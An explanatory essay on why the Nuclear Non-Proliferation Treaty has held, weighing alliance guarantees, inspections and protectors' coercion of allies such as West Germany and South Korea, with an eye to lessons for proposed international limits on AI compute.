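# Why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has held, and whether limits on AI compute would need security alliances

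## What the treaty requires and how well it has been kept

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an agreement in which nearly every state has promised either never to acquire nuclear weapons or, if it already had them, not to pass them on. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are the nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty allows to have the weapons. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. None of these has built a nuclear weapon while it belonged to the treaty, and analysts disagree about why. One popular answer is that a state has little reason to cheat if it can count on a nuclear-armed ally to defend it.

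The disagreement now matters for AI policy too. Some researchers have proposed international limits on AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run advanced AI systems, and the NPT is a natural place to look for a model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the history of nuclear inspections for lessons that could apply to AI chips. But if alliances are the main reason the NPT has held, copying its inspections alone might achieve little.

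### The bargain, article by article

Six of the treaty's eleven articles set out the bargain. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from handing nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping or encouraging a non-nuclear-weapon state to make its own. The word "control" leaves some room for interpretation. The United States keeps nuclear weapons at bases in several European countries that are non-nuclear parties to the treaty, an arrangement called nuclear sharing. Its defenders usually argue that the weapons stay in American custody.

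Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive nuclear weapons, "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, or seek help in making them. The treaty does not define "manufacture". Enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) does not in itself count as manufacturing a weapon, and the treaty sets no point between enrichment and a finished bomb at which manufacture begins.

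Under Article III, each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the UN, that places all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, surveillance and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody is using the material for weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Article III also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards.

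Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to share the technology. This promise is awkward because the plants that enrich uranium for reactors, or extract plutonium from their spent fuel, can also produce the core of a bomb. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear grantmaking at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a state can keep all its obligations and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon. Being able to build a weapon fairly quickly, without having built one, is called nuclear latency.

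Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, an annotated edition by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls the disarmament obligation vague.

Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of the events. The same article provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

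On paper the treaty is lopsided, and no article sets a penalty for breaking it. Liviu Horovitz and Jonas Schneider, of the German research institute SWP, argue in the institute's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026) that 186 non-nuclear-weapon states accept it because each expects its peers to give up the bomb too, so that none falls badly behind. The nuclear powers keep their club small and hold on to more influence over their non-nuclear allies. Horovitz and Schneider distinguish this strategic core from a diplomatic superstructure of peaceful energy and disarmament, which the negotiators added during the talks. Those two subjects have caused much of the public quarrelling since.

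### Guarantees, assurances and umbrellas

The treaty also does not oblige anyone to defend a state that gives up the bomb and then faces invasion. Any protection such a state has comes from other agreements, which differ greatly in strength.

A security guarantee is a commitment, usually made in a treaty, to defend another state if it is attacked. The best-known example is NATO's founding treaty, whose members regard an attack on one as an attack on all. If the state giving the guarantee, the protector, has nuclear weapons and is ready to use them to defend its ally, the ally is under a nuclear umbrella. Strategists also call this extended deterrence. Japan, South Korea and the non-nuclear members of NATO rely on an American umbrella.

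A security assurance is much weaker than a guarantee. It may be a promise not to attack, or to consult if a threat arises, but it carries no duty to fight. Ukraine received assurances in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia pledged to respect its independence, sovereignty and borders. In turn, Ukraine gave Russia the Soviet warheads it had inherited and joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Russia broke its pledge when it invaded, but no other signatory had promised to defend Ukraine. People often call these assurances "guarantees", which obscures the distinction on which the alliance explanation of the NPT depends.

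### Membership, and what people expected in the 1960s

The treaty has 191 parties, five of them nuclear-weapon states. The total includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, there is no definitive legal opinion on whether North Korea is still a party. If it is, then a party to the treaty has built nuclear weapons. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. The first three have nuclear weapons and could join only by giving them up, because the treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

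Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognizes, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons outside the treaty, dismantled them, and joined in 1991. It is the only country to have scrapped a whole arsenal of its own, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads but never had operational control of them, so they do not usually count as former nuclear powers.

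Nine is far fewer than informed people expected. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed in 1960 that every country physically able to make atomic weapons had so far made them. Robichaud cites the scholar Moeed Yusuf's review of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, most of which treated further spread as inevitable. President John F. Kennedy made the most famous forecast at a press conference on 21 March 1963. Robichaud gives Kennedy's figure as 15 to 25 states with a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. A summary of the press conference on Real Time 1960s, a site that retells the decade's news day by day, gives his figures as 10 nuclear nations by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The true number in 1975 was six, or seven counting India, which had exploded a device in 1974 and called it peaceful.

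Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, though, and his warning described what might happen without one. People who quote it tend to omit that condition. A partial ban followed within months, so the forecast is a poor baseline for the NPT's effect, because it described a world in which governments did little.

In the secret study behind the speech, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, listed eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built them, although only China and Israel did so by 1973. Of the four that did not, West Germany, Japan and Australia were American allies, and Sweden was neutral. McNamara was further off in expecting many more countries to follow as costs fell.

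In 1965, a US government Committee on Nuclear Proliferation thought a major American effort could slow or halt the spread of nuclear weapons, but doubted that other countries would go without them indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union kept up their arms race. The two countries continued the race, and the world had more than 60,000 warheads in 1986, but nearly all other countries still did not acquire nuclear weapons.

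### The seven that tried

In the standard chronology of weapons programmes, *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) finds that some 31 countries have at least explored the idea of a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one, and ten ended up with deliverable weapons. Baker uses these data to list seven states that pursued weapons while they were non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT. The table shows each state's efforts alongside the year it became bound by the treaty, through ratification or accession.

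| State | Bound from | Weapons effort while a party |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | Secret uranium enrichment, until the 1991 Gulf War |
| Syria | 1969 | A secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 |
| Iran | 1970 | Secret facilities, under IAEA inquiry from 2002; Iran denies seeking a weapon |
| Yugoslavia | 1970 | Weapons research in the 1970s and 1980s |
| Libya | 1975 | Secret facilities, until it gave up the programme in 2003 |
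| South Korea | 1975 | Purchases abroad in the mid-1970s |
| North Korea | 1985 | Plutonium production; first test in 2006, after its withdrawal |

(Iraq and Syria ratified before the treaty entered into force, so for them the obligations began in 1970.)

The dates support the list, though only weakly for South Korea. Libya and North Korea started their programmes before they joined the treaty and continued them for many years afterwards. Yugoslavia had an earlier effort in the 1950s, but its second took place entirely while it was a member. South Korea's programme dates from the early 1970s, but it ratified the treaty only in April 1975 and the United States soon pressed it to stop, so the overlap is short. South Korea is also the only one of the seven that was under American protection.

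Lists like this are uncertain because such programmes are secret and scholars have to choose a rule for dating them. Jo and Gartzke, who compiled another widely used dataset, date a programme from the year the country's top decision-maker authorised it, and they concede that the evidence for many countries is thin. The list also depends on how "pursuing" weapons is defined. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, which uses Bleek's data, counts a state as pursuing weapons if it has an active programme to acquire them or to become able to build them at short notice. Including the ability to build weapons at short notice goes further than Article II does, so the seven can't all be counted as proven breaches of that article. The list also omits some breaches of safeguards. For instance, the IAEA found undeclared nuclear work in Egypt, which Baker describes as small-scale research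 and not part of a weapons programme.

### Three different questions

"Has the NPT worked?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

Most parties have obeyed the treaty. Only seven of 186 have violated it in more than fifty years. But this record overstates the treaty's effect, because most members never wanted a bomb. If only 31 countries have ever explored getting one, then roughly 160 of today's states have no known history of interest, and their compliance is very weak evidence that the treaty restrains anyone.

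Fewer states have the bomb than was forecast. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) observes that diplomats at the treaty's conferences treat this number as a measure of the treaty's health. It is an odd measure, because India, Israel and Pakistan raised the count without breaking the NPT, which they had never joined, and Iraq broke its obligations without changing the count.

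It is hard to tell whether the treaty caused either result. Mariana Budjeryn, who studies how the former Soviet republics gave up their warheads, wrote in a memo for the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* that the NPT may contribute to restraint, or may merely be the outcome of decisions that governments took for other reasons.

Subtracting Baker's seven programmes inside the treaty from Bleek's total of seventeen leaves ten, of which nine produced a weapon. Of the seven inside, only North Korea's did, and it left the treaty first. This difference is a misleading measure of the NPT's effect because states that join a treaty already differ from those that do not, a problem known as a selection effect. Five of the nine successful programmes belonged to the nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before the treaty existed. The other four belonged to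 countries that stayed outside while they built their weapons, as one would expect of governments that intended to get the bomb. Statisticians have tried to correct for this selection effect without settling the matter. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank's nuclear programme, reports that the quantitative studies reach different results.

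### The failed conference of 2026

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The Review Conference of April and May 2026, in New York, ended without one, as did the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. Three conferences in a row had never failed before. The immediate cause in 2026 was a dispute over a single passage about Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States insisted on including. Iran refused to be singled out, and the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withdrew the draft so that neither country had to veto it in public.

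Some diplomats had warned that another failed conference would be catastrophic. Horovitz and Schneider think this misunderstands the treaty. The conferences deal mostly with the diplomacy built around it, and the consensus rule lets any delegation block agreement over an unrelated conflict. They argue that the treaty's strategic core still suits nearly all governments, which want the number of nuclear-armed states to stay small even when they agree on little else. They point out that a large majority would have accepted even a very thin document, and that delegations praised the treaty in their closing statements. It matters more that they know of no American ally that has decided to build a bomb, and find no evidence of weapons-related technical preparations among the European countries now debating the option.

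They do see two developments that could bring the treaty down. Russia and China might go further in using their nuclear arsenals to shield expansion by force. The United States might also stop providing the security guarantees that, in their account, gave other states less reason to want nuclear weapons for half a century. The countries now talking most seriously about getting the bomb are American allies that have begun to doubt those guarantees. These allies have never been the loudest critics of the NPT's unequal terms.

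## How an ally's protection can remove the need for a bomb

The American allies now debating whether to get nuclear weapons are behaving as the alliance explanation of the NPT predicts. On this view, a country wants nuclear weapons mainly to deter a dangerous enemy. A bomb of its own adds little while a nuclear-armed ally deters that enemy, but becomes attractive again if the ally seems likely to stop.

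The substitution argument, that an ally's protection can remove the need for a bomb, has wide support. Even Sukin, a critic of the argument, describes it in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* as the prevailing view among scholars. Policymakers in Washington consider guarantees crucial for keeping allies non-nuclear, according to *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that military pacts reduced what countries could gain from a bomb, while safeguards and the threat of sanctions increased what they could lose by seeking one. He suspects, though, that a global norm against acquiring a bomb mattered even more.

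The argument is strongest for countries like West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb and a nuclear-armed rival nearby. Many other NPT members never wanted a bomb, so their membership doesn't need this explanation. A country facing a nuclear-armed rival can't be sure of holding it off with conventional forces. Its own arsenal might deter the rival, but would take years and a great deal of money to build, and the rival might destroy the programme before it produced a weapon. A protector already has an arsenal, and extending its protection to one more ally should cost far less than building another arsenal and takes effect at once. By staying non-nuclear, the ally gives up only the security that its own bomb would add to that protection. If the addition would be small, the ally can join the NPT without much sacrifice and has little to gain from cheating later.

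### The trade-off as an inequality

A toy calculation makes this easier to see. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose a state builds a bomb if

V(1 − a) > C + dS

Here V is the security value of a bomb to a state with no ally, and a is the share of that value the ally already supplies, from 0 to 1. C is the cost of the programme, d is the chance that someone detects it, and S is the penalty if they do. The left side is the security the bomb would add to the ally's protection. The right side is what the state should expect to lose by building it.

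Let V = 100, C = 20, d = 0.5 and S = 60, so the right side is 20 + 30 = 50. With no ally (a = 0), the bomb is worth 100 and the state builds it. An ally that supplies 60 per cent of the value (a = 0.6) reduces the bomb's worth to 40, so the state abstains. The decision changes at a = 0.5, where both sides equal 50.

So the protection doesn't have to be complete. How much is needed depends on the right side. If nobody could detect the programme, dS would be zero and the ally would have to supply 80 per cent of the bomb's value instead of half. Alliances and inspections can together dissuade a state from building a bomb, which makes it hard to say how much of the treaty's record is due to each.

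### When protection is not enough

The inequality treats the enemy as a fixed danger, but an enemy may attack the programme. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) build their theory around this possibility. They argue that a state gets the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the bomb would improve its security by more than the programme costs. It has the opportunity if its enemies can't credibly threaten to destroy the programme first. Both depend on how serious a threat the state faces, how strong its conventional (non-nuclear) forces are compared with its enemies', and how well an ally protects it.

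A state that faces no serious threat has no reason to build a bomb. Brazil had mastered the technology for producing weapons-grade material by the 1980s but never built a weapon. "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid," said its navy minister, Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca. "We have no threats." In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) give a similar account of Argentina. It worked with Brazil to get around restrictions on nuclear exports, though outsiders often assumed that it wanted a bomb because of Brazil.

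A state with strong conventional forces has less need for a bomb, but it can also inflict heavy losses on anyone who attacks its nuclear programme. Senior American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb in 1949, but it was too strong for an attack to be worth the risk. Iraq was weak and isolated, and its enemies used air strikes, sanctions and finally an invasion to keep it from getting a bomb. Debs and Monteiro find no case of a weak state building nuclear weapons without a nuclear-armed ally to protect it.

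Protection makes an ally feel safer, so the ally wants a bomb less. But it also makes the enemy less likely to attack, which shelters any weapons programme the ally may have. Weak protection may therefore be worse for non-proliferation than none, because it could deter the enemy without reassuring the ally enough to forgo a bomb.

The inequality can show this if S includes the damage from an attack on the programme. Suppose an enemy would bomb the facilities of an unprotected state, so that S is 200. The right side becomes 120, and the state abstains even if it badly wants the weapon. If the state then gains a weakly committed ally, which supplies 30 per cent of the bomb's value and deters the attack, S returns to 60. The bomb is now worth 70 and the right side falls to 50, so the state builds. If the ally's share rises to 60 per cent, the bomb is worth only 40 and the state abstains again.

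The table sets out what the theory predicts, with a case that Debs and Monteiro use for each situation.

| Serious threat? | Protection | Conventional strength | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | No bomb | Brazil |
| Yes | None | Strong | Bomb | Soviet Union |
| Yes | None | Weak | No bomb | Iraq |
| Yes | Reliable and broad | Any | No bomb | Japan |
| Yes | Doubtful or partial | Any | Bomb, unless the protector prevents it | Pakistan, France |

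A protector can prevent it by offering the ally more protection or, if the ally is weak, by threatening to leave.

Pakistan had some American protection in the 1980s but doubted that it would last. In 1974 its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had said that Pakistan would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. He was hoping for American weapons, and the nuclear programme was already two years old, so the remark is better evidence of what he thought Washington would believe than of what he intended. France wanted its own bomb for a different reason. It belonged to NATO but wanted the freedom to pursue foreign policy aims that the United States did not share.

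The theory's weak point is deciding when protection counts as reliable. To identify a state's nuclear allies, Monteiro and Debs look at the state's latest crisis with its enemy and check which side each nuclear power took. If no crisis makes this clear, they rely mainly on formal defence treaties. This is a sensible way to identify allies, but it can't show how far the state's leaders trusted them. Historians have to judge that trust from documents, already knowing whether the country built a bomb. Almost any alliance leaves some interest unprotected, so they can find a gap if they look hard enough.

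Some countries have considered building a bomb despite having an ally's protection, so the simplest version of the alliance explanation is wrong. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) finds that more than half of the states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States. Five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

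These figures are weaker evidence against alliance protection than they seem. Countries join alliances because they feel threatened, and threatened countries are the most likely to consider building a bomb, so the high rate of interest in nuclear weapons among allies is partly a selection effect. Among America's treaty allies, only Britain and France went on to build an arsenal.

### What makes a promise believable

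In the inequality, a is the ally's own estimate of its protection, and allies are hard to convince. Denis Healey, the former British defence minister, reckoned that American retaliation needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. Both had to worry about a small chance of disaster, which for the Russians meant ruin and for the Europeans meant being left alone.

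That worry is reasonable because using nuclear weapons to defend Paris would put New York at risk, and no court could make a US president do it.

A public treaty makes a promise of protection more credible, because other countries would be less likely to trust a protector that had broken one. Ratification also helps, because a government is unlikely to push a defence treaty through its legislature unless it thinks the alliance matters. But treaties are often vague about what the protector must do if its ally is attacked. NATO's Article 5, for example, commits each member only to "such action as it deems necessary".

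Lanoszka argues that allies look beyond a protector's treaties and speeches to the forces it keeps in the region, and that conventional forces matter most. Keeping troops abroad is expensive, so their presence shows some commitment. The troops would also be caught up in any attack on the ally, which would make it hard for their government to stay out. The French general Ferdinand Foch made this point before the First World War when he said that France needed only one British soldier and would make sure he got killed.

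But a force does more than this if it can hold up an invasion until reinforcements arrive, because the enemy may then conclude that the attack would fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment, which here means threatening a devastating nuclear reply. Lanoszka notes that scholars generally think denial works better. It is especially useful to an ally facing a nuclear-armed enemy, because it doesn't depend entirely on a president's willingness to risk a nuclear strike on New York.

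Lanoszka gives nuclear weapons stationed on an ally's soil less weight than troops as a sign of commitment. He cites an analysis by Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, who found that stationing the weapons there did not strengthen deterrence. The protector has paid to put them there, but that does not make it any more bound to use them.

In mid-1977, a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that the United States could reduce the danger of a South Korean bomb by extending to South Korea the same nuclear umbrella it gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a defence treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its territory. But according to Lanoszka, President Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw all American ground troops had changed the situation. Carter later dropped the plan.

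Since the early 1990s, the American nuclear umbrella over South Korea has relied mainly on forces based far from the peninsula (Lind and Press 2025). American troops stayed, and South Korea has not built a bomb. That fits Lanoszka's view, but it is only one country, and the statistical evidence is less favorable. Debs and Monteiro cite a study in which stationing troops had no effect on an ally's nuclear status.

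He also defines proliferation broadly, counting the acquisition of the means to enrich uranium or extract plutonium without proper safeguards, as well as running a weapons programme. He can therefore include Japan, which kept its options open but has no known weapons programme. It is easier to show that fear of troop withdrawals made allies hedge than that it made them decide to build a bomb.

Consultation is another way to make a promise believable. If officers from both countries plan and train together, the ally can see whether there is a serious plan to defend it and have some say in it. A well-protected ally may be tempted to pick fights, and joint planning also helps the protector spot and restrain this. When the United States gave up peacetime control of South Korea's armed forces in 1994, it kept control of them in wartime.

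### When a promise is too believable

An ally may also fear that its protector is too ready to fight, and Sukin argues that a highly credible nuclear guarantee can therefore backfire. A war over the ally's security would probably be fought on or near the ally's territory, so the protector has less to lose from escalation. The protector may also want to look tough to its other allies. If the ally thinks its protector's readiness to fight could start a nuclear war it would rather avoid, it may want its own nuclear weapons, to rely less on the protector and have more influence over it.

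In 1954, Britain refused to join the United States in intervening in Indochina, largely because it feared a wider war with China. British leaders also hoped that a hydrogen bomb would help them restrain Washington. But Britain already had the atomic bomb by then, so its case doesn't show an ally going nuclear because its protector seemed reckless.

Sukin first tested the idea on the South Korean public in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire* (2020), which argues that very credible guarantees lead some people to fear an American miscalculation, and that this fear raises support for a South Korean bomb. Her summary of the experiment, *Yongusil 103* (2021), reports that this support persists despite the possible consequences of going nuclear. South Korean polls have also found more support for a bomb among people who trust the American commitment more. The polls prove little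 on their own, since people who care a lot about defence may favour both the American commitment and a bomb.

She then ran an experiment with 1,233 people in Britain in April and May 2021. She asked most of them to imagine that Russia had attacked a NATO country, and told them how British military officials expected the United States to respond. She randomly varied whether the Russian attack and the American response were each nuclear or conventional, and whether the response was very likely or very unlikely. Then she asked whether they approved of investing more in Britain's own nuclear weapons. If an ally's protection is a substitute for a bomb, support for that investment should have been lower among people told that an American response was very likely.

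When an American nuclear response was likely, 36 per cent approved, compared with 33 per cent when it was unlikely. When a conventional response was likely, 30 per cent approved. These gaps are small, and Sukin's simplest model gives only weak evidence that credibility has a different effect for nuclear and conventional promises. In that model, chance alone would produce a result this large slightly more than one time in ten. The result passes the usual threshold of one in twenty only after she adjusts for people's backgrounds and views on foreign policy.

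Her figures also provide some evidence for Lanoszka's view. Support for British nuclear weapons was six to eight percentage points lower when the conventional promise was credible than when it was doubtful, though this result is also statistically weak.

The reasons people gave for wanting more nuclear weapons after reading about a credible guarantee give little support to the backfire argument. Only about 4 per cent of those reasons concerned avoiding American escalation, and most were about defending Britain or deterring its enemies. Still, 54 per cent of the whole sample agreed that the American alliance would drag Britain into a nuclear conflict it could have avoided. The experiment also concerned a country that already has nuclear weapons, and it surveyed the public rather than the officials who would make the decision.

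Other research on South Korea points back towards fear of abandonment. Lowther (2023) used expert interviews and polls in *Kim's Nukes, Yoon's Qualms* and found that this fear drives South Korean interest in nuclear weapons. *Breaking Bad* finds that only 34 per cent of South Korean foreign policy thinkers want their government to consider the nuclear option. It reports that they have strong confidence in the United States and predicts that support for a bomb would rise dramatically if they lost it. In another survey experiment, *Reassuring Allies in Times of Crisis*, American military signals, both conventional and nuclear, made South Koreans feel safer from a North Korean attack. That result doesn't quite answer Sukin, because someone can feel safer from North Korea and still worry about what Washington might do.

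Both fears can be real. *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma* (2024) says the current literature treats fear of abandonment as a primary driver of proliferation, but also notes growing research on the fear of being dragged into a war. Sukin herself accepts that a guarantee with too little credibility fails to reassure allies. The evidence that fear of abandonment drives proliferation is stronger, because it includes governments that started weapons programmes, while the evidence for backfire comes mostly from surveys.

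If she is right, the inequality needs a correction, because V would rise with a: a bomb would also give the ally influence over its protector. An ally with a = 0.6 would start building once V rose from 100 to more than 125. Sending it more nuclear weapons could make matters worse. Such an ally might instead ask for a promise of consultation in a crisis, or for a dual-key system, which requires both governments to agree before anyone can launch a weapon. Protectors are most likely to refuse the arrangements that would really constrain them.

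## How protectors have stopped allies by threatening to leave

Alliances may also have kept countries non-nuclear through alliance coercion. An ally may still want a bomb and give it up only because its protector threatens to leave. The threat relies on the same treaties and troops that are supposed to make the ally feel safe.

The best-known version of the argument is Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), a study of West Germany from 1954 to 1969. According to the notice for *Coercive Nonproliferation*, a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, Gerzhoy thinks most theories of proliferation wrongly treat a country's nuclear choices as voluntary.

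In a review, *Article Review 50* (2016), the political scientist Nicholas Miller sets out the theory that an ally with a dangerous enemy wants a bomb as well as its protector's guarantee. However many troops the protector sends today, the ally can never be sure that it will still be there in twenty years. Twelve of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They included South Korea, Taiwan, France, Britain and West Germany, which all hosted American troops and nuclear weapons. Miller writes that if reassurance worked anywhere, it should have worked in these countries.

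Miller thinks West Germany is a problem for Debs and Monteiro in particular, because they expect a reliably protected ally not to want a bomb. The United States shared West Germany's fear of the Soviet Union and kept hundreds of thousands of troops in West Germany, but the West German government was still interested in getting a bomb.

For coercion to work, the protector has to threaten to leave if the ally continues its nuclear programme and promise to stay if the ally ends it. Without the promise, the ally would gain nothing by obeying. The ally must also depend on the protector militarily, because a country that can hold off its enemy alone has much less to fear from the threat.

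### The cost of losing the protector

The inequality in the previous section left out one cost of getting caught, which is losing the protector's help. That help is worth aV to the ally. With a chance d of detection, the ally should expect to lose daV by starting a programme, so it builds only if

V(1 − a) > C + dS + daV

With the earlier values (V = 100, C = 20, d = 0.5 and S = 60) and a = 0.4, the bomb would add 60 to the ally's security. Without a threat to leave, the expected cost is still 50, so the ally builds. The threat adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, which raises the cost to 70, so the ally abstains.

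The next table changes only the amount of protection.

| Protection (a) | Gain from a bomb | Cost without the threat | Cost with the threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 50 | 60 | Builds either way |
| 0.4 | 60 | 50 | 70 | Only the threat stops it |
| 0.6 | 40 | 50 | 80 | Abstains either way |

With these numbers, the threat matters only if a is between a third and a half. An ally with worse protection would lose too little if its protector left, while one with better protection doesn't need a bomb. Real allies are more complicated because a country can depend heavily on a protector it doesn't trust.

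The calculation also assumes that the ally fully believes the threat. If the ally thinks there is only a 50% chance that the protector would carry it out, the threat adds only 10 to the ally's expected loss, making the loss and the gain equal at 60. If the ally thinks the protector will leave no matter what the ally does, *a* is effectively zero and threats have no effect.

### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, in return for its sovereignty. The following year a NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties. The American press then reported that large troop cuts in Europe were being considered. Lanoszka argues that the prospect of these cuts pushed the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, into a secret project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. The project technically complied with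 the 1954 promise because the work could take place abroad. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France, so the United States can't be credited with ending it.

West Germany's intentions were unclear for the next decade. It built a large civilian nuclear industry and objected to early drafts of the NPT. It was the keenest supporter of the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet. Adenauer told President Kennedy that the 1954 promise was binding as long as circumstances did not change.

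Kennedy made the clearest threat in early 1963, after Adenauer and de Gaulle signed a treaty of friendship. He feared a Franco-German bloc outside American control. *The Shadow of Exit from NATO* (Schuessler and Shifrinson, 2019) describes how he decided that West Germany could not count on American protection if it followed France on political and nuclear questions. His letter to Adenauer that February was less direct, warning that Congress and the American public felt unwelcome in Europe and might push for isolationist policies that would weaken Europe's defence. The threat worked, and the West Germans soon added a preamble to the French treaty affirming their loyalty to NATO, but they made no new promise about nuclear weapons.

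Washington found it harder to use the threat to collect money. It wanted West Germany to buy enough American arms to offset the foreign-exchange cost of six American divisions, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, linked the payments to keeping the troops there. Lanoszka reports that in the first year of a 1964 agreement, West Germany paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion due under it. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, finds American leverage more effective, arguing that the United States got a lot from West Germany and South Korea in the 1960s and 1970s because both were so exposed to attack. But paying for troops is a much smaller concession than giving up nuclear weapons.

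Gerzhoy and Lanoszka disagree most sharply about a conversation in February 1968 between Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, an envoy of the new West German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger. Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign the NPT and built its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and "might well be destroyed" in the difficult period that followed. Gerzhoy considers threats like this decisive. Lanoszka replies that West Germany had already decided against its own bomb, and that Barzel left the threat out of his memo to Kiesinger about the meeting. Barzel may have told him in person, but nobody has shown that he did, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty in any case.

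Jonas Schneider responded to Gerzhoy in a published exchange, *Correspondence* (2016). He and Makreeta Lahti have also argued that the Johnson administration rejected a ruthless approach and preferred "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion". The administration also made concessions. It agreed to let inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, carry out the IAEA's checks, which eased West German fears of industrial espionage, and it accepted an initial term of 25 years for the treaty.

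West Germany finally signed the treaty in November 1969, weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, and signing helped show he was serious. Lutsch's *The Persistent Legacy* describes a common interest in keeping Germany non-nuclear that crossed Cold War boundaries, so Brandt could please both superpowers by signing. The new Nixon administration mostly stayed out of it, and one American document credited the progress to an "absence of pressure".

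Still, West German leaders knew how much they depended on the United States. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr wrote in 1968 that refusing to sign would strain relations with "our protector". Kiesinger admitted that in the end there was nothing one could do against a superpower. Lanoszka accepts that this dependence limited West Germany's choices, but he thinks the pressure was too diffuse to attribute to any one American threat. His reading is fair and only partly contradicts Gerzhoy's. The term daV requires only that an ally expects to lose its protection, even if nobody has made an explicit threat.

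The American promise mattered too. Miller points out that in Gerzhoy's own account, West Germany showed interest in nuclear weapons again after the United States dropped the Multilateral Force. Miller also thinks Gerzhoy's theory doesn't make clear how many troops, or how much consultation, would have been enough to reassure West Germany.

### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration announced that it would withdraw one of its two divisions from South Korea, having barely consulted the South Korean government. President Park Chung-hee responded by exploring nuclear weapons and then starting a programme. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) draws on declassified American records and finds that Park first wanted a full arsenal because he feared the United States would withdraw all its troops and nuclear weapons.

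South Korea's nuclear weapons programme was primitive. It needed a plant to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and it had arranged to buy one from France. From 1974 to 1976 the United States worked to shut the programme down. American officials warned that continuing would put the whole relationship at risk, including military ties, and they held up finance for a nuclear power station. South Korea gave up the French plant in early 1976.

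South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, partly because Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. Canada was not South Korea's protector and had no troops there to withdraw.

South Korea is the best case for alliance coercion. It faced a hostile neighbour, relied on the United States for its defence, and backed down under pressure. But it also needed American money and technology, and Lanoszka thinks this was a large part of why it backed down. He calls South Korea an easy target because its nuclear programme had not got far and Washington was keen to show that it took proliferation seriously.

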